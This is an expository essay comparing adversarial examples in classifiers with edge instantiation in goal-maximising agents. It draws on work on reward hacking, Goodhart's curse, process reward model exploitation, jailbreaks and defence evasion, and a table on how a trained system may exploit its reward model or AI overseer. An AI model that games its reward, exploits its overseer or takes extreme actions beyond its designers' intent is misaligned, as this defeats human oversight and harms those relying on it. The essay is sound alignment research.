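# Are adversarial examples and edge instantiation the same phenomenon?

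## What the two terms mean, and what it would be for them to be the same

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a trained model misjudges it. In a typical case, an attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now confidently gives it a wrong label. Edge instantiation is a term from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It refers to the tendency of an agent that maximises a goal to pick an extreme outcome, which the designers would consider a bizarre instance of the goal or not an instance at all. The standard example is an agent that is given the goal of making people smile and fills space with microscopic smiling faces.

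Adversarial examples came out of experiments on image classifiers, and anyone with a trained model can produce them. Edge instantiation came out of thought experiments about agents far more capable than any that existed at the time. Yet both are described as a search for a high score that ends at a point where the score no longer matches what the designers meant it to measure (the intended concept). The scorer is whatever assigns the score (a classifier, a reward model fitted to human ratings, a hand-written goal). More than a decade of laboratory work on classifiers is evidence about agents if the two phenomena are the same, but much of it is irrelevant to agents if they are not.

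### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name. They took trained image classifiers and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label of their own choosing. With x for the picture, r for the change, f for the classifier and l for the wrong label, the problem is

minimise the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l,

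with every pixel of x + r staying inside its permitted range. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In their display for AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the altered pictures all came out as "ostrich", whatever they showed.

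They also compared the changes they searched for with random noise. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, searched-for changes averaging 0.058 in size reduced one small network's accuracy on its training pictures to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the pictures. Inputs that the network misclassified lay close to every training picture, but finding them took a search because random noise rarely produced them.

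Later work mostly turns the problem round: it fixes a budget for the change and looks for the most damaging change within it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state an attack in this way, as a change δ of size at most ε that alters the predicted class. An attacker with a particular wrong class c in mind can look for one by solving

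maximise S_c(x + δ), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every input i,

where S_c is the classifier's score for class c. The limit here is on the largest change to any single input, which mathematicians call the max norm. For small colour pictures a common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of a pixel's brightness.

How an attacker solves this depends on what they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights, so they can compute the gradient of the score. The gradient gives how fast the score rises as each pixel changes, and therefore which way to change each pixel. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The founding experiments used white-box access.

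Researchers were at first puzzled that such small changes mattered, and suspected that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks was the cause. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was linearity instead. A linear scorer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, as many as the pixels in a grey picture 100 pixels square, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If every input moves by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, each move adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, for a total of 1. If a coin toss decides the direction of each move instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their total averages zero, and its typical size is 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01.

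The coordinated change moves the score a hundred times as much as the random one, though no input has moved any further. For a classifier that turns scores into probabilities by the usual logistic curve, a rise of 1 in the score can lift a class's probability from 38% to 62%, while a shift of 0.01 moves it by about a quarter of a percentage point. In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the coordinated change raises the score by ε·m·n, so its effect grows with the number of inputs even when ε, the limit on how far each input can move, stays fixed.

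Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction set by its weight, the error rose to 99%. That is a large step, a quarter of the full range, but people could still read the digits easily. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The same method therefore works on them with the gradient in place of the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. At the same step size, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

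The success of such a crude attack is good evidence that networks are linear enough to be vulnerable to it, but weaker evidence that linearity is the whole cause. That question is still open. Salvatore and colleagues list several rival explanations, including reliance on features that predict the label but break under small changes, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They add that after a decade of work on defences, no network is close to human vision in robustness. The linear account is still worth considering because it is the only one in which every step can be worked out by hand.

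Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "adversarial example". The narrow definition, a natural input plus a small crafted change, is still in use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broad definition that covers any input an attacker designed to make the model err. They then sort attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect. The next may change it visibly as long as the content survives, as when someone crops a pirated boxing match to get past a copyright filter and viewers tolerate the cropping. Less restricted attackers may compose any input that would not arouse suspicion, or any that carries some required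 content. The least restricted may submit any input at all.

The definition of "adversarial example" could settle the comparison with edge instantiation by stipulation. If an adversarial example must be close to a natural input, a universe of tiny smiling faces cannot be one. The broad definition drops that requirement but still requires an attacker who intends the mistake, and an agent pursuing its goal need not intend any mistake. It seems better to treat closeness and intent as differences between the cases, and then ask how much they matter.

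### Edge instantiation

The term "edge instantiation" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in March 2016. Suppose designers have an outcome X in mind and give an advanced agent a function F to maximize that seems to rate X highly. Yudkowsky hypothesizes that, on many kinds of problem, the solution with the highest F lies at an edge of the space of solutions, where it may look like a very unnatural X or like something other than X. He supports this with argument and imagined cases, not experiments.

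The smiling-faces example began as a reply to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, with a recogniser trained on pictures of smiling people, in the hope of producing human happiness. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful agent would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts smiles, the best plan is to make as many as possible, which means making each one as small as possible. He insists that the problem is more than ambiguity in the instruction, because maximising systematically picks an extreme member of the set of things that pass for smiles, rather than the random member that ambiguity would give.

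His other case is the sorcerer's apprentice. The designers ask an agent to fill a cauldron, meaning with about four buckets of water, and it floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. The designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It stays within that limit by building other agents that do the flooding.

Capping the score may not prevent extreme plans. If the goal is worth 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, extra water earns nothing. But an agent that maximises the expected score can still gain by raising the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and it may build a crowd of helpers to refill the cauldron in case something goes wrong. The designers could also make the agent a satisficer, which accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, but flooding the room meets that threshold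 too. Yudkowsky argues that a single maximising step anywhere in the agent's reasoning, such as in the routine that proposes plans, is enough to make the extreme plan the leading candidate. The argument about satisficers is weaker than the earlier ones because it shows only that a satisficer may do something extreme.

The two stories share a name but describe different kinds of failure. A molecular smiley face is hardly a smile, so a recogniser that accepts one is wrong. But a cauldron in a flooded room really is full. The scorer measured fullness correctly, but the designers also cared about the floor. Both are failures to measure what the designers meant, but only accepting the smiley face is a misclassification in the ordinary sense.

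Yudkowsky traces the mechanism to an observation by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. He writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

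### Why a linear goal has its maximum at a corner

An example with two variables shows why. Suppose an agent divides up to 10 units of a resource between a and b, so that a + b ≤ 10 and neither is negative. The allowed points form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Suppose the goal is to maximize 3a + 2b. Using more of the resource always raises the score, so the best point lies on the side where a + b = 10. Along that side, moving one unit from b to a subtracts 2 from the score and adds 3. This net gain of 1 is the same everywhere along the side, so the score is highest when b reaches zero, at the corner (10, 0).

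In this example the goal included b, with two thirds of the weight of a, and b still got nothing. If the goal leaves b out altogether, as in Russell's case, the agent gains even more by moving budget from b to a. The shared budget is what drives b to zero. If b did not compete with a for anything, a goal that ignored b would give the agent no reason to push it either way, which is why Russell says "often" rather than "always".

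The result about omitted variables also holds when the goal and constraints are nonlinear. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version for any goal that rises continuously with the attributes it mentions, under any continuous resource limit in which more of each attribute uses more of the allowance. If the optimisation converges, every attribute the goal omits ends at its lowest possible value. The proof uses the exchange just described. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and score higher.

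Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, where the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An equal split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective, and no attribute can go below zero, its optimum is about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.1.

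Extremes are not inevitable. With diminishing returns, as in the goal √a + √b, the best division of the 10 units is 5 and 5, in the middle of the sloping side. A goal of getting a as close as possible to 4 doesn't favour any edge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with the omitted attributes at their minimum may not be bad. Their guarantee of unlimited harm needs further conditions, among them that an omitted attribute can fall a long way.

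The same reasoning covers the attack on a linear classifier. With two inputs, each free to move by at most ε, the allowed changes form a square, and a linear score is highest at the corner where each input has moved by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With 10,000 inputs, the square becomes a 10,000-dimensional cube with 2^10,000 corners, and the same rule gives the best corner without a search. The adversarial example in the linear case is therefore literally an edge solution, with every input at its limit, although it doesn't look extreme because ε is so small.

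### One formula for both

Both phenomena fit a single description:

maximise S(z) over all z in R,

where S is the scorer and R, the search region, is the set of things among which the searcher may choose. A failure of the relevant kind occurs when the z that the search finds has a high score under S but a low value by the intended concept.

For the classic adversarial example, S is the classifier's score for a wrong class and R is the small box, or ball, around one natural input. For edge instantiation, S is the agent's goal and R is every outcome that its plans can reach. The searcher in that case is a planner, a system that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and rating the outcomes with a scorer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write this down exactly. A policy π (a complete rule for acting) leads to each outcome o with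 probability ρ(o | π), and the agent picks the policy that maximises

the sum, over all outcomes o, of ρ(o | π) × r(o),

where r is the proxy reward, their term for an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want. The planner's version thus has a part that the attacker's lacks, namely ρ, a model of what actions lead to. An attacker who edits a digital picture gets the pixels it chose. A planner gets an outcome only by acting, and only as well as it can predict. Marklund and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the agent knows the true ρ.

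Adversarial examples and edge instantiation both involve bad points that search can find but chance rarely reaches. Random noise had almost no effect on the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested. Random behaviour is also safe under the conditions that Marklund and colleagues set out. They give the example of a humanoid robot running on an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The harm comes when a capable agent optimises hard for a reward that carries too little information about what the designers want.

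The original form of the attack doesn't quite fit the formula. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the classifier's verdict and looked for the smallest change to the input that would produce it, rather than maximising a score within a fixed region. A planner built the same way would look for the smallest change to the world that its scorer rates as a success. This procedure first turned up adversarial examples in classifiers, even though minimising change sounds like restraint.

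### Three senses of "the same"

To call adversarial examples and edge instantiation the same might be a claim about their form, about their cause or about their remedies.

Adversarial examples and edge instantiation are fairly clearly the same in form, since both involve maximising a scorer over a region and arriving where the scorer is wrong. But many other things share that form. Gilmer and colleagues place adversarial robustness under Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and that law also covers schools that teach to the test. Two phenomena can share the form while having different scorers, regions and search methods.

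Anyone who claims that the two share a cause has to explain why the scorer is wrong where the search ends. The linear classifier fails because it gives a little weight to each of thousands of details that people don't notice, and the attack adds up their effects, whereas the cauldron's goal fails because it gives no weight to something people do notice. Saying that both scorers depart from the intended concept doesn't identify a shared cause, because that is true of every scorer that fails. The claim is useful only if it leads to a prediction, for instance that training a scorer to make fewer errors of one kind will also make it less prone to the other.

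The claim about remedies is the practical one. It holds if whatever protects a classifier from adversarial examples also protects an agent from edge instantiation, and vice versa. One test is whether conservative concepts (categories that a system draws tightly around the examples it has seen) would help with both problems.

The two phenomena could share a remedy without sharing a cause, and the reverse is also possible. A common cause would make common remedies likely, because fixing the scorer would then help with both. But weakening the search, which leaves the scorer unchanged, might also help with both even if their causes were unrelated, because a weaker search is less likely to reach the bad points. Nor does a common cause guarantee a common remedy. A defence that certifies a small ball around each natural input may work well for a classifier and do nothing for a planner, whose search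 region has no natural input at its centre.

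## The case that they are one phenomenon

Yudkowsky describes a mechanism more general than edge instantiation, which he calls "Goodhart's curse". Let V be what people value and U the measure of it that an agent maximises. Even if U is right on average, an agent that searches for high values of U will tend to choose options where U overestimates V. His wiki article *Goodhart's Curse* starts with auctions. When many bidders make honest but noisy estimates of an item's worth, the winner has usually overestimated it.

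The same thing happens to an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value, and it happens most where the estimates are least accurate. Yudkowsky imagines ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate averages about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. There is roughly a 90% chance that at least one bad action has a higher estimate than all the good ones.

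Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet written out convincingly when Goodhart's curse applies. In *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, a short comment on his article, Sören Mind (2017) suggested that researchers already knew the conditions from image classifiers. People mostly value high-level features of the world, and an agent might use a neural network to estimate those features from a description of the world's state. If the agent can change the state, it can look for one that makes the estimate as high as possible, much as an attacker changes pixels to fool a classifier. Mind wrote that this is just "the standard problem of adversarial examples". He added that the input space must have many dimensions, as a picture does.

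Sören Mind extended the comparison to searches that use no gradient. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of n options is in effect running evolution on the inputs. An attacker normally follows the gradient, but both optimise an input against a scorer.

The two kinds of search differ greatly in strength, though. In the previous section's example of a linear scorer with 10,000 inputs, the coordinated change raised the score by 1, while a typical random change moved it by 0.01. The best of a million random changes would raise it by only about 0.05. An agent that can repeat the selection does much better. It can try both directions for one input at a time, keep whichever scores higher, and reach the full coordinated change after 10,000 comparisons without computing a gradient.

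### Learned rewards

A year before that comment, Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed adversarial examples among the sources of reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Reward hacking is their term for an agent getting high reward in a way that defeats the designers' intent. They argue that sophisticated reward functions will have to refer to abstract concepts, such as whether the agent has met a conceptual goal. Designers may have to train neural networks to recognise these concepts, and such networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also suggest more broadly that an agent may be able to hack a learned reward over a high-dimensional space if the reward is pathologically high along even one dimension.

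They also describe the agent as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function. The agent may be powerful and will take any route to a high reward, while the reward function is static and cannot respond to attempts to game it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents in a way that further supports the single-phenomenon view, though the paper does not make this argument itself. It separates accidents caused by a wrong objective, which would happen even with perfect learning and unlimited data, from accidents caused by too little data or poor data. A learned reward fits both categories. The network's errors come from limited data, but once an agent maximises the network's output, those errors are part of the objective. The agent can learn everything about the world and still pursue them.

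Amodei and colleagues call adversarial examples just one manifestation of reward hacking, so resisting them would solve only part of the problem. Their cleaning robot, which earns reward for seeing no mess, can close its eyes. It is hard to say that this fools the robot's mess detector, since there is no mess in view. A defender of the single-phenomenon view could reply that the black image is also an input on which the reward departs from what the designers meant. But every scorer that fails has such inputs, so this does not show a shared cause.

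### The argument in premises

The argument for a single phenomenon can be set out as follows.

1. A learned scorer departs from the intended concept on some inputs unlike its training data.
2. A searcher that selects by score moves towards the inputs with the highest scores, including inputs unlike the training data.
3. Among those unfamiliar inputs, high scores are disproportionately errors.

If all three premises hold, the search will probably end at an error. The premises don't depend on whether the searcher is a person attacking a classifier or a planner deciding what to do, which is the main reason for calling the two phenomena one. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still uses this reasoning, attributing reward hacking partly to strong optimisation that drives systems towards regions where the proxy extrapolates poorly.

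### Does the scorer have to be imperfect?

A scorer can pass every ordinary test and still be badly wrong in places. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in a space of many dimensions. The network could only learn a boundary shaped like an ellipsoid, and a correct boundary had to lie between the two spheres in every direction. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes ended inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network misclassified some points on the spheres.

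Davis concludes that a function that judges nearly all natural actions correctly is still unsafe for guiding an agent's enormous search over unnatural ones, because it may behave very differently on them.

Yudkowsky had made a stronger claim in a 2018 comment that Davis quotes. The comment criticised the research agenda of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and co-author of *Concrete Problems*. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, to leave "weird squiggles" in the functions it produces, like those that adversarial examples expose in existing networks. He did not think that, by the time people try to build general AI, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence could find, or that any feasible amount of computing power would remove them. But he took the image research seriously, and said he would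 recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow said he could use it.

Christiano guessed that adversarial examples are a problem of scale. A network needs more capacity and more data to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to get most of them right. With enough of both, he thought, adversarial training (attacking the model and retraining it on the results with correct labels) would probably make it robust to such alterations. He agreed that a model trained on normal inputs may do badly on the strange ones that powerful optimisation produces, but developers can keep training it on whatever strange inputs their system is currently producing. He was more worried about a rare failure so bad that nobody gets the chance to correct it.

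So Christiano denies premise 1, that the scorer has to stay imperfect in the places that matter, and accepts most of the rest. The exchange is weaker evidence for the single-phenomenon view than it looks, because both men assumed that we can learn something about errors in agents from errors in image classifiers. They disagreed about whether anyone can fix these errors.

Davis, who says he is not an expert, leans towards Christiano's view. He cites experiments in which pictures optimised to fool adversarially trained classifiers also changed what people saw in them, which suggests that the classifiers had come closer to human perception. A reader commenting on the essay objected that adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker may do and a correct label for each attacked input. Both are easy to supply for pictures, because a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a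 cat. If the attacker is a superintelligent planner, there may be no useful limit on what it can do, and people would have to judge situations unlike any they have seen. This seems a serious gap in the case for optimism, because making the network larger does not provide more correct answers to train it on.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that greater capability alone is not enough to remove these errors. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of the games. This shows that a system can play better than any person and still have errors that a weaker searcher can find, though the researchers say the result may not carry over to other domains. They also gave subjective probabilities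 for when someone would solve adversarial robustness, by which they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe: 20% before transformative AI arrives, 45% afterwards, and 35% never.

Some computer vision researchers treat image recognition as a small version of alignment. People can recognise a tortoise but cannot write down how they do it, so engineers teach networks the ability through labelled examples, much as they try to teach them values. On ordinary tests, the network and the person agree almost everywhere. The inputs they disagree on are so rare that they never appear in random samples, but there are still huge numbers of them.

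In the linear example, the changes that raise the score substantially are both rare and numerous. There are 2^10,000 ways to move each of the 10,000 inputs up or down by the full amount. Fewer than one in 2^1,800 of these achieves at least half the maximum rise in the score, but that is still more than 2^8,000 ways.

These researchers conclude that vision is a good place to start, because the problem is narrower and has established benchmarks. A decade of failure there is a bad sign for the harder case. The analogy gives good reason to think that a concept nobody can state is hard to convey, but less reason to think that a solution for pictures would also work for goals.

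### Does the agent search for high scores?

Many proposals for aligning a powerful system rely on a second machine learning system to help train or check it. FAR.AI calls the first the main system and the second the helper. A common helper is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to rate the main system's answers. If training pushes the main system towards whatever the helper rates highly, it also selects for exploiting the helper's mistakes. The main system is then an attacker on its helper, even if it intends no deception, because the adversary may just be gradient descent. Adversarial examples therefore don't require an attacker's intent, which seemed to separate them from edge instantiation.

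The strength of this pressure depends on what the helper is for. FAR.AI's researchers rated several arrangements by their own judgement.

| Role of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that supplies the training signal | Medium | High | High |
| AI overseer that helps people judge the main system | Medium | High | High |
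| Source of behaviour for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitator that consults copies of itself to handle harder questions | High | Low | Medium |
| Tool for auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system that learns by imitation tries to match a set of demonstrations, and the closest it comes to reward hacking is overfitting to them. A model that answers hard questions by asking its own copies easier ones has a reason to avoid questions the copies would get wrong. It knows its own weaknesses and could exploit them very effectively, but it gains nothing by doing so. An auditing tool supplies no training signal, although it creates some pressure if developers use its results to decide which training runs to keep.

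Premise 2 is therefore true of some system designs and false of others. People who think the comparison depends on how an agent chooses its plans reject this premise for many agents. They think an agent can use its values to choose a plan without searching for the one that scores highest on those values.

### Are the highest scores mostly errors?

Yudkowsky gives a case in which chasing a proxy works well. Suppose that people want X, that only Y is visible, and that the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. If the agent finds an option whose Y is four standard deviations above average, the expected X is two standard deviations above average. That is half the apparent gain but still very good, and the chance that X is below average is only about 1%. Sören Mind explains that the example contains no high-level feature computed from a flexible input, so the search has nothing to manipulate.

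He also described a case that goes badly. Suppose the true value of every option lies between 0 and 1, while the error in its score follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among a million options, the largest error will be nearly 5. The winning score will be about 5 or more, and at most 1 of that can come from the option's true value. The outcome depends on how far the errors can rise compared with the true values.

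The smiling-faces goal goes wrong in a similar way. Yudkowsky points out in *Goodhart's Curse* that making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, so the intended outcome scores well. But it might still achieve only about 10^-30 of the number of smiles possible, so a search for the maximum would not select it.

Premise 3 clearly holds in the classic attack on a classifier, because every picture within the permitted distance of a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so any high score for "ostrich" in that region is an error. A planner's search region usually contains real successes as well as errors, and which of them scores highest is an empirical question. People who think the phenomena are different also question whether "error" in this premise means the same thing in both cases, since the cauldron in the flooded room really was full.

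Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried both kinds of search on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a worked solution. They began with a classic-style attack on flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using gradients to find up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the score when added to a solution. Against the smallest model, from the Skywork family, the attack raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same tokens raised the average on the following year's problems from 0.305 to 0.924. They were mostly formatting marks and connectives such as "Therefore". The score from a larger Skywork model rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

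Tiwari and colleagues then trained language models by reinforcement learning, with process reward models scoring the solutions they wrote. This training uses only the scores and reinforces whatever scores well. The trained models reached rewards above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the problems right, and about 43% of the gain in reward came from stylistic shortcuts. This is some of the best evidence for the single-phenomenon view, because a gradient attack and ordinary training both drove the scores of bad solutions close to the maximum.

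The Qwen model is harder to reconcile with this view. It resisted the added tokens, apparently because it scores a solution by its worst step, and text that raises one step's score tends to lower another's. Yet reinforcement learning still exploited it by producing minimal text that avoided mistakes because it had no substance. A defender of the view can reply that the scorer was the same and only the search region had grown, from a few added tokens to the entire solution. But the model's robustness to the attack did not protect it from being exploited in training, and the minimal answers it rewarded did contain no wrong steps.

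## The case that they are different phenomena

People who think adversarial examples and edge instantiation are different phenomena can point to failures like the Qwen model's, where the scorer measures its quantity correctly but the result is still useless.

### A goal that contains no mistake

Suppose a programmer writes the goal in Yudkowsky's cauldron story by hand, as a count of the buckets of water inside. Nothing is trained, so there is no training data for the agent to stray from. The count would be correct for every possible outcome, but the outcome with the highest count would still be a flood.

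An adversarial example, by contrast, requires a mistake. In the framework of Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, whereas the water in the flood is measured correctly. The fix also differs, because measuring the water more accurately would not make the goal more complete. Yudkowsky adds that if human values were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme outcome would be what people wanted.

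The best reply is that adversarial examples don't need a learned model either. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to fool a hand-written classification program, that camouflage and disguises deceive people, and that people can misjudge slightly altered pictures when they see them only briefly. So whether the scorer is learned or hand-written does not distinguish the two phenomena.

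The remaining difference is the mistake itself, and an example from Gilmer and colleagues shows why it matters. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could use a lot of expertise to alter it subtly so that the detector misreads it, or they could knock the sign over. Knocking it over can succeed without any labelling error, which Gilmer and colleagues take as a warning that the study of adversarial examples may be leaving out something important about the system's security. The flooded room is a similar case, because it is edge instantiation even though no input has fooled anything.

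### Scores that are too low

Attackers often want a low score. A spammer wants a spam filter to give a readable advertisement a low spam score, and a malware author wants a detector to give working malware a low score. A planner looks for high scores, so it passes over outcomes that its scorer underrates.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a version of this asymmetry for a very simple search, in which a system generates N answers and picks one that a reward model accepts. Let p be the share of generated answers that are right and α the share of wrong answers that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every right answer, then as N grows the chance of picking a right one approaches

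p / (p + (1 − p)α).

Generating more answers can make up for a reward model that scores right answers too low, but not for one that scores wrong answers too high. If 20% of answers are right (p = 0.2) and the reward model accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones (α = 0.1), then out of 100 answers it accepts 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones. The chance of picking a right one is 20/28, or 71%, however many answers are generated. If the model instead rejects every wrong answer and 90% of the right ones, it accepts only 2 answers in 100, but both are right, and there is a 98% chance that it accepts at least one answer out of 200.

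Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found much the same when they trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added chosen mistakes to a perfect verifier (a program that marks answers right or wrong). In one run, the verifier rejected right answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark, then became about as accurate as they would have with a perfect verifier. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers close to the right one, accuracy stopped rising early, because by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. The worst result came from a verifier that accepted anything containing the word "python". The models learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and training collapsed.

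There are two good replies. First, low scores do have effects. The models in this experiment changed how they wrote to avoid them, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that a model in training can learn to avoid a systematic error as well as to trigger one. Second, the theorem treats each kind of error alone, but real reward models make both. If the reward model in the example above accepts a tenth of the wrong answers and also rejects half the right ones, it accepts 10 right answers and 8 wrong ones per 100 answers, and the chance of picking a right one falls from 71% to 56%.

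The other reply is that a planner's total score can be too high because one part of it is too low. If the agent filling the cauldron loses points for any water that a detector finds on the floor, it scores higher when the detector misses a puddle. It therefore has a reason to fool the detector, just as a spammer has a reason to fool a spam filter.

These replies shrink the difference a good deal but don't remove it. A saboteur could put a sticker on a full cauldron so that a trained scorer rates it as empty. The cauldron with the sticker is an adversarial example, but no planner that maximises the score would put the sticker there, because it lowers the score.

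### The ball around a natural input

The classic adversarial attack searches only within a small ball around a natural input, whereas a planner's search is not restricted in this way. If this restriction were part of the definition of an adversarial example, the two searches would have little in common.

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that the ball was a poorly motivated convention. They counted well over fifty papers on defences that used it, most of which cited security as the reason. But they found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice. Attackers may benefit from subtlety, but they can usually do without it. The ball is also a poor measure of subtlety. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it counts as a large change when each pixel is compared with its old value.

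The simplest objection in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" concerns the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model misclassifies an ordinary picture. Many of the defences the paper reviews raised the error rate on ordinary pictures, which made this attack more likely to succeed.

Researchers used the ball because a picture that has barely changed keeps its label, so they can test a model on any number of new inputs without asking anyone to label them. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, it did not carry over, because the most successful defences essentially optimised for the ball itself. They demonstrated this on the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had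 yet broken within its ball. When they changed only the background pixels, by large amounts, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, typically after about six tries.

The ball has since lost its central place, largely because researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that work on language models almost always lets the attacker submit any input. They explain the change through jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards and make it produce harmful content. An attack on an image classifier has to keep the image's content fixed, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to a natural input, because instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt was.

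Gilmer and colleagues had asked for more realistic attackers, and the field now studies them. Rando and colleagues think this has made success harder to define and the worst attack harder to find, and they note that people working by hand still find better jailbreaks than automated methods do. They consider robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient for security, and they think that narrow problem remains largely unsolved. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case in its title. Measurable rules did not guarantee good defences, however. The same paper notes that attacks adapted to particular defences got past more than 50 that leading venues had published.

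The ball is therefore a weak reason for calling the phenomena different. Someone writing a jailbreak resembles a planner in the relevant respect, since both can choose freely and both aim at a fixed standard of success. The history is still a reason to be careful with the laboratory evidence. If a defence built for the ball fails when someone draws a line across a digit, its success inside the ball is very weak evidence about an agent with far more options.

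### A benchmark without an adversary

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, an essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, goes further than Gilmer and colleagues and calls adversarial examples "overrated". People in alignment often compare them to Goodhart's law, but he thinks the comparison is only an aid to intuition. Under Goodhart's law, the AI itself picks an input to maximise something and may or may not handle it badly, whereas an adversary deliberately looks for inputs that the AI handles badly. He thinks the two cases share only the fact that models make errors in some parts of the input space.

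He also argues that the problem of adversarial examples is too broad to be useful. Suppose that one model is 99% accurate, another is 99.9% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. About 1 input in 100 fools only the first model, and about 1 in 1,000 fools only the second. An attacker can therefore search for inputs on which the models disagree, and about 10 out of 11 of them will fool the first. This attack works on any model for which a better one exists, so a complete solution to adversarial examples would require perfect accuracy on every problem.

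A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that this proves too much. A cat detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats is a worse detector, but a close-up of the sun is not close to any picture an attacker would start from, so it shouldn't count as an adversarial example. Maxwell replied that he was using the broad definition, under which any input chosen to cause a mistake counts. His argument depends on that definition, because under the narrow one a model could in principle have no adversarial examples and still make many errors.

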